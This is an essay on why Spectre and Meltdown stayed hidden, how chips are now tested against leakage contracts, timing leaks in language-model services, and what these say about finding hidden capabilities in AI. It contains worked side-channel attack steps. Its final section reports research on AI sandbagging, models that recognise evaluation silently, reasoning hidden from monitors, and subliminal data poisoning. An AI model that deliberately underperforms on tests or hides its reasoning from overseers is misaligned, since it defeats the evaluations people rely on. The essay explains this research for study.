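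Percival's technique could in principle have recovered a byte from discarded instructions. The nearest cache on the Pentium 4 he used had 32 sets with 64-byte lines. Suppose the secret byte is 84, and a researcher writes a test program in which the processor guesses wrong and transiently uses the secret to choose a position in an array that starts at the first cache set.

1. The program fills the whole cache with its own data.
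2. The transient instructions read the array at position 84 × 64 = 5,376. This is line 84 of the array, which belongs to set 84 − 64 = 20, since the sets repeat every 32 lines.
3. The program times its own data and finds that set 20 is slow. In binary, 20 is 10100, the lowest five bits of the secret.
4. The program repeats the experiment with a multiplier of 8. The read is now at position 672, which is in line 10, so set 10 is slow. In binary, 10 is 01010, the highest five bits.

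Together the two measurements give 01010100, which is 84. Other reads would disturb some cache sets, so a real program would have to repeat the measurements, as Percival's did. It wouldn't need two threads, though. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer had already measured the cache before and after a single call to the victim on an Athlon 64, which lacks simultaneous multithreading.

Few people have tested speculation leaks on chips as old as the Pentium 4, so this experiment might have failed. A Spectre test later worked in part on a Core 2 Quad, an Intel chip from the late 2000s. Missing tools partly explain the delay before 2005 but are a poor explanation afterwards. Even before 2005, researchers had the equipment, since the Pentium already had a cycle counter and any program can read its own array, but they lacked a published method.

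### Doubt among the experts

By 2016 the people best placed to find Meltdown expected to fail. Fogh and the Graz group were sceptical and put off pursuing the idea, and Horn's team thought a direct read was unlikely to work. Fogh published a negative result in July 2017 and drew the wrong conclusion from it, but he continued his research.

This delayed the discovery less than it might seem. About ten months passed between the hotel-room conversation in August 2016 and June 2017, when Horn's team read kernel memory, less than a tenth of the roughly nine years Intel had been selling chips with the flaw. People who tried in earnest usually succeeded quickly. Thomas Prescher of Cyberus had promising code after one night, and the Graz group succeeded five days after it gave the topic to a student.

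Other researchers may have had the idea earlier and dismissed it without telling anyone, so doubt delayed the discovery by at least ten months. In his oral history, Kocher describes a similar habit among engineers, who build a system they don't know how to break and assume nobody else can break it either. The Graz researchers made a related assumption about a system somebody else had built.

Researchers also worked faster once the doubt was gone. Hill counts three known variants in January 2018 and a dozen by October, though the chips and the measuring techniques had hardly changed. Many more people were looking because they now knew that such attacks worked.

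### Hindsight and secret discovery

The pieces are easy to pick out now that we know how they fit together. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) argues that the flaws were not obvious, since "some very smart people" came remarkably close to Meltdown in the summer of 2017 and still missed it.

Kocher points out that security problems often come from two parts of a system that each work as intended but interact badly, and that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. A processor with 20 notable features has 190 pairs. Spectre combines three features (caches, branch prediction and speculative execution), and 20 features make 1,140 groups of three. In 2006 researchers had no reason to single out this group.

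The argument has limits, because those three features are the main reasons modern processors are fast, and someone who set out to check combinations would probably have begun with them. Kocher himself warns about survivorship bias in accounts of research, including his own, since nobody hears about the ideas that came to nothing. Researchers before 2017 had many other plausible leads, and several of these produced good papers. Allowing for hindsight weakens Kocher's claim that someone should have found the flaws 15 years earlier, but it doesn't show that anything prevented an earlier discovery.

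Someone may also have found the flaws earlier and kept quiet. McLellan writes that the weakness had been "hiding in plain sight" for 15 to 20 years without anyone noticing, except maybe the US National Security Agency and its equivalents. Governments certainly knew about side channels early. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Side Channels* describes how NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding equipment against leaks, starting in the 1960s. Sibert and his co-authors did their 1995 review of Intel's chips for an NSA programme.

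The evidence shows that the agencies had the interest and much of the knowledge, but not that they had the attacks. The 1995 review mentions timing through the cache but no way to read forbidden data, though an unclassified review might have left out anything more serious. Anderson adds that after the Cold War people realised that usually nobody had been listening to the equipment NATO had shielded, so an agency's worry about a leak is poor evidence that anyone was exploiting it. If an agency did find Spectre early, that would suggest that the flaws were not too hard to find and that few public researchers were looking.

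### Which explanations carry the most weight

| Explanation | 1995–2005 | 2005–2014 | 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded work counted as harmless | strong | strong, even among people who attacked caches | weaker from 2016 |
| People expected side channels to reveal only what a program did with its secrets | weak, because there were few attacks | strong | weaker after the attacks on KASLR |
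| Architects and security researchers worked apart | strong | moderate, with some exceptions | weak |
| Software was easier to attack and paid better | strong | moderate | weak to moderate |
| Few strangers shared a machine | strong | weaker as cloud computing grew | weak |
| Tools were missing | moderate | weak | none |
| Experts expected to fail | no evidence | no evidence | moderate, worth about ten months |

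The years from 2005 to 2014 need the most explaining, because researchers then had a fast way to read the cache, a growing number of shared machines worth attacking, and Intel's own description of speculative fetches. The two explanations rated strong for those years are both beliefs about what could leak, and each made the other harder to question. People who thought discarded work left nothing behind had no reason to look for a side channel in it, and those who thought side channels revealed only a program's behaviour had no reason to ask what data the discarded instructions had held.

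Easier targets and smaller rewards are probably enough to explain why nobody looked before 2005. After 2014, attacks on KASLR weakened both beliefs while the number of researchers grew, which would explain why several people found the flaws at about the same time. Expert doubt then delayed Meltdown by some months.

Kocher's estimate of 15 years would put the discovery in 2003, which seems too early because nobody had yet published a cache spy. By 2007, a group that asked the right question could probably have demonstrated variant 1 of Spectre, and it could have found Meltdown soon after Intel's 2008 chips went on sale.

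## What changed once designers knew that discarded work can leak?

After January 2018, processor designers could no longer assume that discarded work was harmless. They and the developers of operating systems and compilers first had to close the leaks in machines already on sale. Meanwhile, researchers looked for a way to specify exactly what a processor may leak, so that anyone could test a chip against the specification.

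### Repairs and their cost

Intel's newer chips no longer have the Meltdown flaw. In *SoK*, a survey of software defences, Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2021) write that chip makers can efficiently prevent most attacks of this family, either in a new design or by updating the microcode, a low-level program inside the processor. Older machines rely on page-table isolation, Linux's version of KAISER.

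Spectre is harder to repair because the victim is allowed to read the secret. The most direct defence is to stop speculation where it is dangerous. Intel's lfence ("load fence") instruction was originally meant to keep loads in order. Intel now defines it more strictly, so that lfence waits for all earlier instructions to complete and no later instruction starts until lfence has finished. A programmer can put it between a bounds check and the read that follows to make the processor wait for the result of the check before reading.

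This loses the time that speculation saves. In the earlier example of a loop that waits for memory on each pass, an lfence after each branch would bring back the full 3,400 cycles of waiting. Few programs wait for memory that often, but Cauligi and colleagues still call barriers at every load or branch "prohibitively slow".

Compilers therefore try to use fewer barriers or faster ones. Microsoft's C++ compiler looks for code that resembles known Spectre gadgets and protects only that, but it misses similar code that is just as vulnerable. Another method, speculative load hardening, makes loads harmless when the processor has guessed the wrong path. It stops variant 1 but is slow because it protects every array access, including the many that could never leak anything. Google's Chrome browser moved websites into separate processes, which doesn't help against Spectre attacks that work between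 processes.

For variant 2, chip makers changed the predictor. Newer predictors label each prediction with the privilege level it belongs to, so a prediction trained by an ordinary program shouldn't affect the kernel. Chip makers also offer a barrier that clears predictions when the processor switches between programs.

### Leakage contracts

These repairs dealt with known attacks. To catch unknown ones, designers need a rule for what a chip may reveal. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues proposed such a rule, now usually called a leakage contract, in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020).

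A contract specifies what an attacker may learn from each instruction. One contract might allow the attacker to learn which instructions a program officially runs and which memory addresses they use. Running a program from a given starting state then produces a contract record, the list of everything the contract allows the attacker to learn. It also produces a chip record, which is what the attacker can actually observe in the caches, the predictors and parts of the reorder buffer. A chip satisfies the contract if the following holds for every program *p* and every two starting states *s* and *t*:

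if contract(*p*, *s*) = contract(*p*, *t*), then chip(*p*, *s*) = chip(*p*, *t*).

If two runs look the same under the contract, an attacker must not be able to tell them apart on the real chip. Both runs start with the caches and predictors in the same state, so any difference must come from the program's data.

Consider a bounds check like the one in variant 1:

```
if (y < size_A)
    temp = B[A[y] * 64];
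```

Suppose *y* is out of range and points to a secret byte, and two runs differ only in that byte, which is 84 in one and 85 in the other. The check fails in both runs, so the program as written never reads A or B. The two contract records are identical, so the contract requires the chip records to be identical too. But a chip that wrongly predicts "in range" loads position 84 × 64 = 5,376 of B in one run and 85 × 64 = 5,440 in the other. These are in different cache lines, so the chip records differ and the chip violates the contract.

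The definition doesn't mention branch prediction or any other mechanism, so a chip that leaked the byte in a way nobody had thought of would also fail it, as long as the leak affected something the attacker can observe.

Guarnieri and colleagues used the definition to compare several contracts on a simple mathematical model of a processor:

| What the attacker may learn | Processors that satisfy the contract | What is left to the programmer |
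|---|---|---|
| instructions and addresses on the official path | simple ones that run in order without speculation | the usual constant-time rules |
| the same, plus those on wrongly guessed paths | ordinary speculative ones | keeping secrets off the wrong paths too, for example with barriers |
| instructions, addresses and loaded values on the official path | speculative ones that hold back data loaded on a guess, or work that depends on it | bounds checks for sandboxes, but more for cryptography |

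The last row shows a gap in several proposed hardware defences. They protect data that a program loads only because of a wrong guess, which is enough to keep a web page's script inside its sandbox. But an encryption program loads its key as part of its correct execution, so these defences don't stop a wrong guess from exposing it. Researchers had previously studied sandboxes and cryptographic code separately, which made such gaps easy to miss.

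### What chip makers promise

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, explains that if a chip satisfies a contract, and a program's contract record never depends on its secrets, then the program is safe on that chip. The programmer doesn't need to know anything about the chip's caches or predictors.

His example is a processor that takes 32 cycles to divide two numbers, or 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that lets only the dividend leak is false for this chip, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 take different times although the dividend is the same. A contract that lets the divisor leak is true but broader than necessary. The tightest contract allows an attacker to learn only whether the divisor is one of those two values.

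Chip makers have published narrower guarantees. Arm and Intel each offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they work on, and RISC-V has proposed extensions that would provide a similar guarantee. None of these rules out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke considers it an open question how to express the guarantees as contracts. Constant-time code therefore still has no guarantee against the kind of leak that Spectre exploits.

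A mathematical proof that a chip satisfies a contract is possible so far only for fairly simple processors, such as the small open-source RISC-V core Ibex. Commercial chips are much more complex, and outsiders can't see their designs.

### Testing chips against a contract

Outsiders can still test a finished chip. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, described a tool, developed partly at Microsoft, that searches for violations automatically:

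1. It writes a short random program and many random inputs for it.
2. It runs the program on each input in an emulator that follows the contract, including any wrong guesses the contract allows, and stores the contract records.
3. It runs the program on the real chip with the same inputs and uses a cache attack such as Prime+Probe to get the chip records.
4. It looks for two inputs with the same contract record but different chip records.

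The tool compares contract records only with each other, and chip records only with each other, so it needs no model of the chip's internals. It runs the inputs one after another, so that each run trains the predictors for the next and causes a variety of wrong guesses.

The researchers first tested an Intel Skylake chip against a contract under which speculation reveals nothing. Within a few minutes, Revizor found a violation that was a form of variant 1. They then loosened the contract to allow that leak and switched off the chip's patch for variant 4, in which the processor wrongly guesses that a load doesn't depend on an earlier store, and Revizor found that variant too. When they allowed both leaks, it found a new, minor variant of Spectre. On average, it took under two hours to find each of four known types of leak.

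Revizor also showed that on Intel's Coffee Lake chips a store can change the cache before it retires, contrary to an assumption behind some proposed defences.

These results bear on why the original discovery took so long. The tests used an ordinary desktop PC and Prime+Probe, a technique from 2005. The researchers say the searches were short because leaks of this kind appear in many programs, and a random search needs to hit only one. That suggests the flaws were easy to find for anyone who had written down what shouldn't leak. But Revizor's developers already knew about Spectre and wrote the program generator to provoke speculation, which a tester in 2007 might not have done.

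### From one program to another

The original tool tested code that ran entirely inside the kernel. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended it to check whether data leaks between virtual machines, between programs, from the kernel to programs, or from the host to virtual machines. In 88 machine-days of testing on three Intel and three AMD chips, they ran almost 30 million test programs and took over 20 billion measurements. The tool found every known leak that could appear in the set-up and four new ones, with two false alarms.

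Two of the four new leaks were serious, and both affected AMD's Zen 4. One let a virtual machine read, one bit at a time, any data another virtual machine had recently used. The other let an ordinary program recover data from roughly the last 32 stores, even those made by the kernel. The remaining two revealed only unimportant settings, but they contradicted AMD's claim that its chips were immune to that type of leak.

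The campaign also tested patches. Marking kernel pages as not present in the program's map, a common way to hide them, did not stop Meltdown on the vulnerable chip. Removing the entries completely did, but the chip still leaked data from its internal buffers until the researchers added an instruction to clear them. They also used the tool to test a Linux patch for a leak through the division circuits and found that it didn't work. That patch had nearly been merged before outside reviewers objected.

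A clean result is much weaker evidence than a violation, because nobody can measure how much of a closed chip's behaviour the random programs have exercised. When the researchers repeated tests that had found a leak, using different random programs, the tool missed it about 4% of the time. They also list cases their tests leave out, including code that changes itself while it runs and attempts by one program to train the branch predictor against another.

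### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Two later attacks exploited those gaps. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) attacked the privilege labels that Intel's newer predictors put on their predictions. The predictor records a branch some time after it runs, and it tracks changes of privilege level separately. If a program runs a branch and immediately enters the kernel, the predictor may record the branch after the switch and label it as the kernel's. The program can then steer the kernel's speculation, which the labels were meant to prevent.

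The attack read kernel memory on fully updated Linux systems across six generations of Intel processors. On the Raptor Cove design it read 5.6 KiB a second, nearly four times as fast as Jann Horn's variant 2 attack in 2018. Oleksenko and colleagues had also tested a Raptor Cove chip, but their random programs contained no indirect jumps by default, so their tests couldn't have found this leak.

The attack is also hard to predict from a description of the defence. Labelling each prediction is a sound idea, and the flaw is in the order in which two parts of the chip receive their information. In its announcement, *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Intel said that its microcode fix left standard benchmarks within normal variation, and it dismissed tests that make many system calls in a row as artificial. Intel also said it knew of no real-world exploits of any transient-execution flaw, though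 such attacks leave few traces.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that VUSec's Branch Target Reuse attack can leak data from Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The attack relies on compilers that replace code while a program is running, which Revizor doesn't support.

Another attack exploits the few nanoseconds between cleaning the predictor and using it. Two MIT researchers used it to get around protections from both Intel and AMD, as Bada (2026) reports in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*. They read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel chose to pay the researchers a bounty.

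Chip makers have also been wrong about which of their own products are vulnerable. AMD disclosed the two serious Zen 4 leaks in July 2025 and said its newer Zen 5 chips didn't have them. In November 2026 it corrected this and announced a third, related leak. The 2025 campaign had covered Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 4, but no Zen 5 chip. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already protected its virtual machines from one another, but that customers still had to patch their own systems to stop leaks between programs. Neither company reported any attacks.

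### Checking ideas before anyone builds them

All these tests examine chips already on sale. In *Opening Pandora's Box* (2021), Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues instead searched the research literature for ways to speed up processors, on the reasonable assumption that future designers would do the same, and studied what seven kinds of optimisation would leak. Each would either expose data that had been safe or expose more about data already at risk. If a chip used all seven, no value that a program computed with or stored would be safe.

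Their main example is a prefetcher that examines the contents of memory. Ordinary prefetchers detect that a program is reading addresses at regular intervals and load the next one early. This doesn't help a program that reads X[Y[Z[i]]], where each value gives the position of the next read. Researchers had therefore proposed a prefetcher that recognises this pattern and follows the chain, four steps ahead, and Intel had patented it.

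Suppose Z has 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99, and an attacker's program runs the loop inside a sandbox that checks every read:

1. At i = 96 the program reads Z[96], which is allowed. The prefetcher looks four entries ahead and reads Z[100], just past the end.
2. The attacker has put the number 1,000,000 at that place in memory, so the prefetcher reads Y[1,000,000]. This is far outside Y and holds a secret byte, 84.
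3. The prefetcher loads X[84] into the cache.
4. The attacker times the cache to find out which entry of X arrived. If each entry fills one cache line, this reveals the whole byte.

Barriers and other Spectre defences don't help, because the program never reads outside its arrays, even transiently, and the processor makes no wrong guess about a branch. By changing the number in step 2, the attacker can read any memory that the sandbox is supposed to protect. The researchers analysed this attack on paper because they had no chip with such a prefetcher, but they simulated another of the seven and used it to break constant-time cryptography.

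The warning proved accurate. In 2022 members of the same group showed that Apple's M1 chips had a prefetcher that follows values in memory. In 2024 researchers used it in an attack called GoFetch to extract keys from constant-time code. The M1 went on sale in 2020, so Apple couldn't have used the 2021 study, but it still shipped a feature with this weakness more than two years after Spectre was disclosed.

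Some builders of new RISC-V processors also seem not to have checked for such leaks, or to have checked and accepted the risk. Spectre was already public when SiFive and T-Head announced the out-of-order designs that researchers successfully attacked in 2026. According to SC Media, defences developed for other architectures don't carry over directly, partly because RISC-V chips vary so much and give software no way to inspect the relevant features. These chips therefore lack the protection against well-known attacks that x86 systems have built up since 2018.

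### Flaws found with AI

Researchers have begun to use AI systems for some of the slow experimental work of finding processor flaws. *ProcReverser* (2026) presents a team of AI agents that works out the internal behaviour of closed processors to analyse their vulnerabilities, similar to what Horn did by hand for Haswell's predictor in 2017. Related projects from 2026 use language models to write demonstration attacks and look for side-channel leaks.

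Most of the confirmed discoveries so far concern software close to the processor. In a five-month review, Intel and Google found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems in the part of Intel's Xeon chips that isolates a customer's virtual machine from the company hosting it. They used manual review, custom tools and AI-assisted code analysis, according to Network World's *Intel says Google engineers spotted Xeon vulnerabilities* (2026), which doesn't specify how each flaw was found.

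Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a clearer case. An unreleased research model helped the company find a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. The code had been public for 18 years, so secrecy can't explain why the flaw took so long to find. The fix may take months to reach the machines that need it.

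### Language-model services

Companies that run large language models have adopted two time-saving techniques that processors also use, guessing ahead and caching, and both have leaked information about users.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally the whole model has to run for each token. In speculative decoding, a smaller model or a lookup table guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, keeping the guesses before the first wrong one. If a service sends tokens to the user as soon as it has checked them, a step with four correct guesses produces a bigger network packet than a step with none. This difference in size is visible even when the text is encrypted.

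In 2024 Jiankun Wei and colleagues showed that someone watching the network could use these sizes to identify a user's question. The attacker first records the pattern of packet sizes for a set of possible questions and then finds the closest match to the victim's. This worked more than 90% of the time for three speculative decoding methods, and almost every time for one of them. The attack can only identify questions the attacker has already recorded, so it is much weaker than Spectre at reading arbitrary secrets. One of the methods guesses by looking up text in a stored collection, and a user could also extract that collection at more than 25 tokens a second.

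Wei and colleagues suggested adding filler to packets to hide the number of tokens, or sending the tokens from several steps together. Filler uses more bandwidth, and grouping tokens makes the text arrive less smoothly.

Prompt caching leaks in a way closer to Flush+Reload. A service stores its intermediate work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can send a prompt and learn from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same text.

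In 2025, Chenchen Gu and colleagues tested whether commercial language-model services leaked information through prompt caching. They sent some prompts that should already be in the cache and others that should not, and used a statistical test to decide whether the response times differed. They sent the two kinds of prompt from different accounts to find out whether customers shared a cache, and detected sharing at seven providers, including OpenAI. The timings also gave evidence about the unpublished internal design of one OpenAI model.

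Giving each customer a separate cache removes this leak, but the system then has to do some work twice. Several providers changed their systems after Gu's group contacted them. Later in 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that packet sizes and timing could reveal the topic of an encrypted conversation with many commercial models. OpenAI, Mistral and others responded by adding random amounts of filler to their replies.

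## What does the episode show about untested capabilities in learned systems?

For about ten years after the Pentium Pro went on sale, nobody published a program that could spy on another program through the cache, and nobody reported that discarded instructions leaked information. The lack of reports should have been reassuring only to the extent that people were likely to find such a leak if it existed. The same is true of tests that find no dangerous capability in a large language model, which developers use partly to decide whether to release it.

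### What a search that finds nothing proves

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a system has a certain flaw. Let *d* be the probability that a search would find the flaw if it exists. A search can come up empty because the flaw exists and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or because there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pd*, so after an empty search the probability of a flaw is

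*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p*, the probability that a flaw exists before anyone searches for it, is 0.5, and a search finds nothing. If the search would have caught the flaw 95% of the time, the probability falls to 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5%. If it would have caught the flaw only 5% of the time, the probability is still 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%, and people have learned almost nothing from the search.

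Each empty search multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that the search would find the flaw if it existed. If ten teams search independently, each with a 30% chance of finding an existing flaw, and all find nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.7¹⁰, and a probability of 50% falls to about 3%. If all ten look in the same place with the same method, they count as one search, and the probability falls only to 41%. Fogh's remark that researchers start from the edge of the same map suggests that processor research was closer to the second case.

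The years before 2005 resemble the case with *d* at 5%. Few people were looking, they had no published cache spy to use, and almost everyone treated discarded work as harmless. The lack of reports is also evidence that *d* was low. Given that the flaw was there, the chance of no reports was 95% if *d* was 5% and 5% if *d* was 95%, so this favours the lower value by 19 to 1.

The following decade is a better warning, because researchers searched hard and published many leaks. Their methods were likely to find a table lookup that depended on a key, but very unlikely to find a leak from instructions that never retired. The same search can have a high *d* for one flaw and a *d* near zero for another. Revizor, for example, seldom missed a leak it had found before, but its test programs could not reveal Branch Privilege Injection.

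Spectre shows that a processor feature can go twenty years without a known flaw and still have one, but it gives little basis for estimating how often this happens. People remember the case because a flaw was eventually found, and nobody writes the history of a feature that caused no trouble for twenty years and was in fact safe.

### Processors and language models, point by point

A language model is a learned system. Engineers write a training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does.

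Processors come with an exact definition of correct behaviour, and Spectre escaped notice partly because the affected chips met it. Language models have no such definition. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) knew of no rigorous definition of what it means for a model to have a capability, so *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* gives an informal one. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would produce such answers. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a prompt for translating French words can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. In these terms, Intel's chips had possessed the capability to leak kernel memory since at least 2008, but exhibited it only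 when somebody ran the right three instructions.

Without a definition, developers can't conclude that a language model is safe because it conforms to a specification, which is roughly what people concluded about processors. But testers also have nothing like a leakage contract to compare the model with, so they have no general way to search for violations that nobody has thought of.

Chip designers know a processor's parts because they chose them, so someone at Intel could have looked up whether a forbidden load passes on its data. The developers of a language model can't look up the equivalent, because training produced the internal parts and nobody labelled them. But anyone with the weights can observe far more of the model than Horn could of Haswell's branch predictor. They can read every intermediate value, copy the model, and rerun the same input with one component switched off.

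The closest parallel in learned systems is work that doesn't appear in the output. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to spot problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* a growing concern at Anthropic that more of the computation happens without appearing in this text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

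But AI researchers don't presume that this hidden work is harmless, whereas most people did presume that about discarded instructions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for examining it. One network turns a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) into a written description, and a second network tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, so the description has to carry information about the activations. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the activations indicated that the model was being evaluated, although its text never mentioned this. They confirmed the findings with independent methods.

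A processor discards its transient results, and an attacker needs a side channel to recover them, whereas a language model's internal activity feeds directly into the words that follow and can affect what the model does without any leak. Timing leaks in language-model services work more like Spectre, but they expose users' conversations and reveal little about what a model can do.

Testing is easy for both processors and language models once someone knows what to test. Meltdown takes three instructions and a timer, and a language model often needs only a prompt. Far more people write prompts than ever timed processor instructions, and companies now pay for searches on a scale that processor research lacked before 2018. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method that would find ways around its safeguards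 at least as well as the hundreds of people in its reward programme combined. According to the report, Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the reward programmes that tested its biological-weapons filters from April to September, and marked the goal as completed in October.

For the kinds of misuse that such a system looks for, *d* is probably much higher than it was for processors in 2004. It is still hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Elhage and colleagues' observation that people routinely find new capabilities in a large model years after its training. Processors had a milder form of this problem, since their instruction set is a finite list.

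Repair looks much faster for language models than for processors. Kocher thought chip makers might need up to 30 years to stop making vulnerable chips, whereas a company that runs its own model can replace it for every user at once. It can't, however, recall weights that people have already downloaded.

It is harder to tell whether a repair has worked in a learned system than in a processor. With KAISER, it was clear why Meltdown had almost nothing left to read. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which training meant to remove a dangerous capability only hid it, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) brought it back. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a shallow attempt at removal could leave a model that still has the capability but does badly on tests.

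### A preference passed on through numbers

Researchers can measure how good a search is if they plant the hidden thing themselves. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues did something like this in 2025 with an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small models whose weights are public:

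1. They instruct a model, the teacher, to love some animal, such as cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 that pass.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on these answers. Fine-tuning means further training on a small set of examples. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
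4. They ask the student about its favourite animal with 50 different prompts, 100 times each.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal far more often than it did before. Cloud's group found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but much less consistently in open models, where it worked for only four animals.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a method that freezes each of the model's weight matrices *W*₀ and learns a small addition to it:

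*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, *α* sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complex the change can be. For a teacher with a preference for wolves, the student answered "wolf" 9% of the time at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for an untrained student. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights.

It also depends on the system prompt, a short text placed before the conversation, such as "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." The table shows how often the student answered "wolf" at rank 8.

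| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
| empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

A tester who questioned the student in the middle row with an empty prompt would see 13% and could easily put the difference from 8.9% down to chance. If the tester happened to use the ChatGPT prompt instead, the student would name wolves almost every time. The gap comes from a detail of the training that has nothing to do with animals, and a tester who didn't know about the training would have no reason to try the ChatGPT prompt.

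The researchers traced much of the effect to single words. In a student trained with the Qwen prompt, they switched on the learned additions only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and most of the preference came back. When they switched them on everywhere except at that word, very little remained.

It is still unclear why number lists carry a preference. One proposal is that a model's representations of certain numbers and words are entangled, so training it to produce a number also makes an unrelated word more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the few places where the biased teacher picks a different digit than an unbiased model would. Leaving those places out of training removes the effect.

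*Subliminal poisoning is the LLM version of a buffer overflow*, a post by Epos Labs, compares subliminal poisoning to a bug that lets an input spill past the memory set aside for it. Spectre seems a closer comparison, since subliminal learning breaks no rules. The filter in step 2 works as intended and lets through only valid lists of numbers, but it checks the content of each answer, and the information is in a statistical pattern across thousands of answers.

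The comparison is limited because Kocher and colleagues read memory with under 0.01% errors, while subliminal learning is erratic. Nief and colleagues couldn't produce it in Llama 3.1, and for some animals it never appeared. Their scoring is also rough. It counts only the exact word, so it gives no credit for "wolverine", a common answer from students whose teacher loved wolves. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. That fits their own results well, but it may not explain the strong results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works. The comparison is also limited because a liking for wolves is a trait, which is easier to acquire than a skill.

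### Capabilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide real skills by answering well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise copying a much weaker model. This imitated a company concealing a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' emissions, and a future model underperforming on purpose during tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. They worried that either might happen. Because the password restores full performance, the researchers know exactly how much a tester has missed.

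They then tried to recover the skill without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some behind a different password. With poor examples, performance stayed lower no matter how many they used. That could become a problem if a model's hidden skill exceeds what people can demonstrate.

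In those experiments, the testers knew that every model had a lock. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, didn't tell the testers which models were hiding abilities. One team prepared five models that looked harmless, two of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on certain tests. The team could also give any of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception.

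The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

The formula above assumes that a search never raises a false alarm. If it flags innocent systems with probability *f*, the probability of a flaw after an empty search becomes

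*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If *d* and *f* are equal, this equals *p*, and the tester has learned nothing from the search. In the first round, the team flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three models that were not sandbagging, so its verdicts were no help. Five models are too few to estimate either rate.

Fine-tuning on one correct example of the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models in the final game. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that works only 22% of the time would succeed on both models about 5% of the time. If the detection rate *d* is 0.22 and the prior chance of a hidden skill *p* is 0.5, a search that finds nothing still leaves a 44% chance that the model has one.

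Training on examples from other tests, on which the models weren't sandbagging, didn't work, so a tester had to pick the right skill to look for. The training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging at all, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues recommend training to remove possible sandbagging, but think that detecting sandbagging will need more research.

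Newer methods change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a locked model's activations when it answered honestly and when it didn't. They found a direction along which the activations differed, measured their usual position along it during honest answers, and set them to that position on every question. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions.

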